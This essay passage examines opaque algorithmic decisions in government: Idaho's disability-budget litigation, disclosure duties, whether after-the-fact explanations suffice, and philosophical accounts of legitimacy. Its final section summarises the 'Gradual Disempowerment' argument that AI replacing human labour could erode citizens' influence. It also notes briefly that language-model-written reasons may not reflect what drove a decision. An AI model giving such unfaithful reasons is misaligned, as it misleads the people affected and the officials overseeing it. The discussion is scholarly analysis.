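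In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. The court blamed the department's decision to delay the launch, not its choice of supplier. Before the department chose this assessment, a working group that included the participants' lawyers had compared three, and apparently nobody had asked whether the manual could be made available. The state still had no new system in November 2025, nearly ten years after Winmill's first order to fix the old one.

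Participants have lost less from the delay than this suggests. In the meantime, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the court's earlier order stopping the cuts had restored about $30 million a year in support. The state bears most of the cost of the delay, some of which it could have avoided by including a disclosure clause in the contract.

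Cofone and Strandburg think that a public agency shouldn't be the one to decide what it discloses, because it acts on the public's behalf but has interests of its own. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An estate agent, for example, may want a quick sale more than a high price. When an agency argues that its model must stay secret to stop cheats, it may be right, but the same secrecy would also hide a biased model or a contract that wasted money, and the public can't tell these cases apart from outside.

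Under one proposal, if an audit found one kind of error much more often than the other, the law would presume that the agency has to disclose more. For example, 150 of 1,000 refusals might be wrong but only ten of 1,000 approvals. The agency could try to rebut the presumption. Disclosure could happen in stages and differ by audience, so a claimant might get the facts that counted against her while an independent expert got the code.

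This proposal is better than arguing about whether to publish everything or nothing, but it depends on the agency knowing its errors. Idaho had never checked how many people its tool left with too little, so it had no error rates that could have revealed the problem. An agency that preferred secrecy would have a reason not to measure its errors. The proposal therefore needs a duty to test like the one Winmill imposed, with random samples and someone other than the agency to judge which results were wrong.

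### Whether an after-the-fact explanation is enough

An agency that cannot interpret its model may try to meet these duties by using a second method to explain each result. Whether this is enough depends on the kind of explanation and the purpose the law requires it to serve.

A counterfactual explanation is most likely to satisfy a legal duty to give reasons in Europe, because the Court of Justice suggested something very similar. If the agency reruns the model that made the decision, it can truthfully tell a claimant that she would have qualified if she had £2,000 less in savings. She can then check whether the agency recorded her savings correctly. But the court also required an explanation of the principles actually applied, and an agency that picks one true counterfactual out of many can leave out the ground she would most want to challenge.

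Explanations that credit each fact with part of the score are less promising. Because models with different rules can produce identical credits, a court that saw only the credits couldn't tell which rule the office had applied and so couldn't decide whether that rule was lawful.

A language model could write reasons that look better than either. It could fill in Winmill's form with a sentence such as "Your sister told the assessor on 4 May that you now dress yourself". This reason is specific, and the man can check it with his sister. If she never said it, the agency can remove the remark from the file and run the model again, but the model may produce the same budget with a new reason. The man would then have disproved the stated reason without changing the result. An agency can test for this in advance by deleting the stated reason from a few hundred files, rerunning the model, and counting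 how often the result changes. If it rarely does, the letters do not explain the decisions. A result can also stay the same because the file contains a second sufficient reason, in which case the letter should have included both.

The Houston standard raises a different difficulty because it requires something the person can test. An explanation doesn't meet that requirement, just as the laboratory's description of its methods couldn't replace the urine samples. If the supplier has retired the version of the model used to refuse a claim, the agency can describe how the system generally worked but, much like the laboratory, can't let anyone repeat the test. To meet the standard, the agency would have to keep the exact version, the prompt and the file for as long as a person can appeal. Even then, a model that gives varying answers might not reproduce the original answer.

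After-the-fact explanations do least to discipline the decision-maker. An official who has to write down her grounds before she stops a benefit may notice that she has none. If software generates the grounds after a model has produced the decision, nobody has to work them out beforehand. In the humanities grants case, the judge could identify the unlawful criterion because she had the prompt, and a polished explanation of each cancellation might have drawn attention away from that criterion.

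Reasons that come after a score can be genuine only if the official examines the evidence, reaches her own view and signs reasons that would support the decision if the score did not exist. The Wisconsin Supreme Court asked judges for roughly this. It works if she is prepared to decide the other way when the evidence doesn't support the score. If she has 72 seconds and the recommendation is already on the screen, she is more likely to look for facts that fit it, and the letter would read the same in both cases. To find out which had happened, a court would have to check how long she had the file open and how often she disagrees with the recommendations.

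## Whether government by opaque systems can be legitimate

Even if a council obeyed every law on giving reasons and hearing appeals, people could still dispute its right to govern them with a system nobody understands. Political philosophers call the right to make and enforce binding decisions "legitimacy". A legitimate council has the right to refuse someone a flat even if she thinks the refusal is wrong. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it.

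Two decisions from the housing example help to compare the arguments. One is the refusal of the woman who scored 0.41 when the threshold was 0.47. The other is the council's policy of ranking applicants by their predicted risk of registering as homeless within a year, which may put families staying with relatives near the bottom of the list.

### Danaher's argument

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) makes the best-known case that opaque systems threaten legitimacy. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. His concern is separate from privacy, since a system could collect data with everyone's consent and still work in a way that nobody can follow.

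Some philosophers judge a procedure's legitimacy only by its results, and others only by how it treats people. Danaher considers both, because he thinks either view alone leads to odd conclusions. On the first view, officials could treat a witness cruelly whenever this produced more accurate evidence. On the second, a respectful procedure would be legitimate even if it reliably led to terrible decisions.

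Anyone who gives weight to results has to deal with an argument that Danaher takes from David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or main authority.
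4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds authority.

Estlund calls rule by experts "epistocracy" and thinks it lacks legitimacy because people subject to a procedure need a justification they can understand and couldn't reasonably reject. Experts may be unable to give one, even when they are right.

Danaher puts an algorithm in the expert's place. Officials may defer to it for the same reason that people defer to experts, because it seems to reach better results. His own argument continues the numbering:

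5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
6. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits the scope for both.
7. Therefore, such reliance threatens the legitimacy of decisions.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is room, so a book may sit beside a kettle. Workers know the system is meant to save space and time, but they can't find anything without its directions. He fears that public offices could end up the same way by adopting one useful system after another.

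Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than a system's general aim, though not every technical detail, because treating them as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors that count against them. A defender of opaque systems might reply that knowing the aim is enough. If people know that a tax agency's software looks for likely evaders, perhaps they don't need to know what triggers an audit.

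By this standard, the housing office owes the woman it refused more than a statement that its model predicts homelessness. She should be able to find out what counted against her and dispute it. Councillors and residents also need to know roughly whom the policy will favour to debate it properly. Both explanations are difficult to give because the model combines 500 decision trees.

Danaher does not claim that opaque government is always illegitimate. An algorithm can limit participation without ending it, and Danaher gives weight to results as well as procedures. If the 500 trees prevented many more evictions than a points table would, that gain might outweigh the loss of understanding.

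### Resistance and accommodation

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to resist algorithmic government and even sabotage it. Danaher doubts that they could, because the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also doubts that they should. Tax agencies, for example, are often short of staff, and software can find signs of evasion across financial records that no inspector would connect. Dismantling this software could cost hospitals and schools money.

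Resisting automated systems could also deprive some people of fairer treatment. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that privileged people may prefer human judgement because it favours them. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks a careful agency might reduce bias through automation.

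He also doubts four ways of keeping the systems while preserving people's role. The most familiar is human review. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewer can't properly examine its reasoning. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts have to take their word, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

Another proposal is to improve people's thinking with drugs or implants. Danaher defended such enhancement in earlier work, but here he argues that even the cleverest human could not follow a system that combines billions of data points. Enhancement might narrow the gap between citizens and experts but not the one between people and machines. He is even less impressed by the idea that citizens should record officials with their own cameras and sensors. A recording can show what an official said to an applicant but not why a model gave her a low score.

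The last proposal, which has become much more practical since 2016, is for people to have algorithms of their own. The refused woman can now show her letter to a language model, which can explain the housing rules and draft an appeal. But it can't examine the council's model unless the council gives it access, and she may send the appeal without understanding it. Danaher anticipated this second problem by looking at chess teams that paired people with computers. Strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often, so the best partners deferred to it. He also considers joining human minds directly to computers, but regards this as highly speculative.

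Danaher concludes that some combination of legal review and enhancement is the most promising response, but doubts that the enhancement will arrive in time. Whether his pessimism is justified depends on how much understanding a legitimate government needs.

### How much understanding is enough

Few governments have ever fully met Danaher's first condition. Most voters couldn't explain how their government calculates pensions or approves a new drug, and they have little incentive to learn, because studying policy takes time and one vote rarely changes anything. If legitimacy required citizens to actually understand each procedure, almost no modern state would be legitimate, whether or not it used algorithms.

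A weaker condition is more plausible. Legitimacy can be a matter of degree, and a lack of understanding can count against a decision without making it illegitimate. A government that adopts an opaque system then has to show that the benefits justify what citizens lose. This weaker argument is harder to refute, but it no longer rules out the 500 trees in advance.

To meet even the weaker condition, a council must do more than publish its code. Anyone could in principle learn to read the code, but applicants for social housing are among the people least able to spend months studying statistics or to pay someone who has. Most of the people who could follow the published model would never have to apply for a council flat. To make the policy understandable to those who live with it, the council would have to pay for independent advice or write a much plainer account.

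Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions whether opacity is itself the problem. On this view, opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to a further wrong, such as a breach of officials' duties to the public or of the public's rights. Volkov adds that an algorithmic decision-maker doesn't seem to be bound by those duties in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human rulers apply to it with less force. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate therefore needs new grounds.

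The first part of this is helpful. If the refused woman can't appeal because nobody can tell her what to dispute, the office has wronged her, because the system's opacity denies her a fair chance to object. The opacity would matter less if an independent adviser could reopen her case from the beginning and ignore the score. The second part hardly applies to the housing office, because the council adopted the model and an official signed the letter, and both have duties whether or not the software does. Volkov's point would matter more for a system that governed without officials.

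### Understanding a system without reading it

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no system has to be inscrutable. He thinks people who call a model a black box pay too much attention to its machinery and too little to those who chose it. Outsiders can ask why the model was judged suitable for its purpose, and they can study its inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards. Kroll calls it malpractice for an agency to deploy a model without adequate grounds for thinking it suitable.

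His example is a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. The correlation might be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily change what they wear. A reviewer who asked what the model was supposed to measure would reject it without having to trace its calculations.

This approach suits the council's policy. Residents could ask who decided that the model should predict homelessness registrations, whether anyone considered overcrowding or illness instead, and how it ranks families staying with relatives. The office could answer these questions without anyone reading the model's trees. *Transparency as design publicity* builds on Kroll's idea and proposes explaining a system's design so that the public can judge whether its use is justified.

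The refused woman gets much less from it, because she might learn that the office had good reasons to adopt the model, but not why the model gave her 0.41. Kroll accepts this and opposes an individual right to explanation, partly because such a right doesn't address effects on whole groups and does little to change the balance of power between a person and whoever runs the system.

Kroll also underestimates how much an agency may not know about a model it has good reason to use. Tests may show that the 500 trees predict registrations well, while nobody notices that they give weight to the number of letters in a street name. The office would then know the model's purpose and success rate, but not that it refused some people for an indefensible reason. Outside tests could reveal this, but only if somebody thought to vary the street names.

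His claim that opacity is a choice is more convincing. He argues, for instance, that engineers can make any computer system repeat its results exactly, so a public body that can't reproduce a decision has done poor work. An agency that rents a language model from a company may have no control over whether the model's results repeat. But it chose to rent the model, and could have left the decision to its staff or run a fixed version on its own machines.

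### Whether critics hold machines to a double standard

A caseworker's mind is opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics expect too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may say she rejected an applicant because his income was too low when his scruffy coat also influenced her, and she may not know that it did.

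Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three levels at which one can explain behaviour. One could explain why a clerk rejected a form by describing the activity of her nerve cells, the way her memory and attention work, or her belief that the signature was missing and her wish to follow the rules. People ask clerks only for the third kind of explanation, and Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of automated decisions should likewise aim to give ordinary practical reasons. They also think that demanding a full account of how a system works internally could keep useful systems out of government.

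In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is sometimes justified. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Their position is compatible with holding both to the same standard in other situations.

There are several reasons to want more from a machine than from a clerk in public administration. The housing model replaces the judgement of many caseworkers, so one hidden mistake can affect all 900 refusals. Colleagues can often guess how a clerk might go wrong, because they know what it is to be tired or prejudiced, but they are less likely to guess that a program has mistaken surgical ink for a sign of cancer. A tribunal can also question a clerk under oath and punish her if she lies, whereas a language model can answer the same questions but has no job or liberty to lose.

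Machines are easier to test from outside than people are, so even someone who wants both to be equally accountable could reasonably ask for more tests of the machines.

The comparison is a reason not to assume that offices were easy to understand before they had learned models. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector*, a 2026 interview study, found that people often experienced existing digital systems as authoritative but only partly intelligible, and had to accept the results or work around them. If such an office removed a learned model, its staff might defer just as much to the next system. But that is an argument for improving the whole office, and the woman who was refused still needs an answer even though her neighbour never got one either.

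### What officials owe the person refused

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) opens with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what crime he is accused of. Vredenburgh sees a milder version of his situation in Washington, D.C., which began rating teachers with a complex, secret model in 2009. Dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs.

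Vredenburgh argues that people subject to opaque decisions lose the chance for what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them and getting mistakes corrected. Self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people can't avoid and that give some people power over others. For example, a person who doesn't understand her council's housing rules can't take her application to a rival council, the way she could switch to another shop.

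To protect this ability, the institution must tell people the rules and the main reasons for them. People also need to know what generally leads to the result they want, such as which debts to pay off first to improve their chance of a loan. These explanations concern the rules, so they need not describe an official's private motives or every step of a calculation.

Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of unfairness could take the place of an explanation, and responds with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs. All the employers used a personality test, and all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible disability discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father with that expertise, and a "red" score would have meant little to them. More people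 could have challenged the test if the employers had also had to explain why they thought it was relevant.

The main objection is cost. A simple explanation may be useless, and a detailed one may be impossible to follow without an expert. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules at a high level and that people should have free access to experts. An agency could keep a complex model and use a simpler set of rules to explain it.

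That solution could fail the refused woman. Suppose the simple rules reproduce the housing model's result for 950 of the 1,000 applicants and give the opposite result for the other 50. If she is one of the 50, the office would be explaining why she should have got a flat. For some of the 950, the results could also match only by coincidence. The free expert would need access to the real model, at least to test whether the factors in the explanation made a difference in her case.

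Vredenburgh's account works better for the policy. She points out that an agency learns little from a public consultation if it asks only whether people support a rule. The council would have to say that it plans to rank applicants by their risk of registering as homeless, and explain why it chose this outcome. A family living in a grandparent's spare room could then reply that they are homeless even though they aren't on the register.

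Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from such a right, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. The council's policy could be judged this way if the council followed up the families it refused and counted those who ended up without a home. But the refused woman could not learn from a low error rate whether the council had wrongly refused her.

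### What officials owe everyone else

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, not to the person they decided about. He sees his account as complementing Vredenburgh's. In his view, good results are not enough to justify power, and the people who use it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to use it, which in a democracy comes from the public's authorisation.

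Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which counts for little if someone doesn't know what she is agreeing to. In his example, a town lets a computer choose 1,000 litter wardens at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. The stranger may really be a warden, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey, because secret authority of this kind is not authority.

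He therefore proposes a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine whether officials are using power properly and with the right to do so. For an automated system, that includes being able to learn which rules it applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, and who was responsible for each choice. The office should also disclose when a small change in the data, or an arbitrary choice between two equally good models, would have produced a different result. The housing office would have to admit that 40 households got their result because of the version it happened to install.

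The account sets a demanding standard for the council's policy, since residents would need a record of who chose the outcome to predict, what values lay behind the choice and which elected body approved it. Lazar thinks this matters even when the policy turns out well, because officials act in the public's name. He compares a community that can't find out why its officials act as they do with a person who follows a horoscope and happens to prosper. Such a person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

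The woman who was refused may not get an explanation of her own case. Lazar doesn't require officials to explain every decision, as long as they can do so when called on, and an explanation of the whole system may be enough. If the refusal was correct, she may have no complaint of her own, although everyone else can still object to how the office made the decision.

Relying on the public to check these systems is risky for people who depend on services that most voters never use. The majority might be able to check a housing model but not bother, and a small group could lose out for years. Vredenburgh's right to explanation helps because it belongs to the person with the strongest motive to use it. But individual rights can't replace explanations to the public, because no one can see a pattern across a whole group from a single person's explanation letter.

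In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is wary of relying on disclosure or counterfactual explanations, because both leave citizens dependent on people who control or understand the technology. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise how the state uses its power. An expert employed by the council would do little to address her concern. An expert whom tenants could choose and dismiss would do more, though tenants would still have to trust the expert.

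Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean that people widely believe those in power have a right to it. On this view, even an accurate and harmless system can face a legitimacy crisis if the public doesn't accept its authority. Abiri wants law to leave important rules to bodies that people already recognise, to give reasons in locally familiar forms, and to guarantee credible review of decisions. The council would then vote on its policy in public and keep a stable record of changes. The refused woman would get a short letter in plain language and an impartial review that could correct the rule as well as her result.

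These are sensible measures, but public belief is an unreliable test of whether a government has the right to rule. A language model could write refusal letters so courteous that people stopped complaining about an unfair policy. Abiri's account is more useful as a warning to officials who think good test results will be enough. Danaher, Vredenburgh and Lazar ask whether the public would be right to accept the system.

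### If governments no longer need people

Danaher ends with the possibility that interlocking systems will grow beyond their builders' control. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues broadened this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to keep them going. If AI gradually takes over that work, people could lose their influence, perhaps permanently, without any sudden seizure of power.

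A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices, enforce its laws and fight its wars, so they can put pressure on it by striking, refusing orders or leaving. Elections matter too, but rulers respect the results partly because ignoring them would provoke people whose cooperation they need. If most tax came from automated companies, and machines did the work of clerks, police and soldiers, a government could ignore its citizens with much less risk.

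This can happen without anyone intending it. An agency automates to reduce its costs, and a government that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals. Changes in one part of society can also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that grow rich from automation could use their money to influence politicians and the media, who might then remove obstacles to more automation.

Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency warned the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she switched off the automated findings. An agency without such staff would have no one to give that warning, and no one who might refuse to carry out a bad policy. In the housing example, the refused woman might win a right to human review and find that no remaining official knew how to assess a case. The council might still vote on its policy every year, but rejecting the model would hardly be a real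 option if nobody could run the service without it.

Opacity makes such a change harder to notice, but a readable system could cause it too. A points table can replace caseworkers, and citizens who understand every line of it may still have no way to make the government change it. The kind of explanation Vredenburgh and Lazar want would therefore not be enough to answer this argument.

One objection is that governments already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Law, elections and decency protect them. This is evidence that economic usefulness isn't the only source of political influence. But these people live among relatives, carers and neighbours whose work governments do need, so their position doesn't show what would happen if governments needed almost nobody's work.

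Countries that live off natural resources offer a partial test of this argument. Their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work, though they still need people to staff offices and police the streets. Several oil states are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a country can keep its government responsive if those institutions are in place early enough.

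Others object that people will stay in control if AI systems reliably do what they are told, but that depends on who gives the instructions. A system that obeys a minister doesn't give the refused woman any influence over the minister. Citizens could also use AI to examine budgets, organise campaigns and file appeals they could never have afforded before. It is very hard to predict whether this would make up for losing the power to strike or refuse orders, because governments would have the same tools and usually more money.

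The argument also depends on a long series of predictions, and people may intervene before the loss becomes permanent. Australia's aged care dispute is a modest example. After the government stopped assessors from overriding the formula, public pressure led it to promise a change in the law. This is evidence against any claim that automation quickly silences the public. It is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the danger to grow as governments come to need people less, because Australian ministers still depend on older voters and on the assessors who visit them at home.
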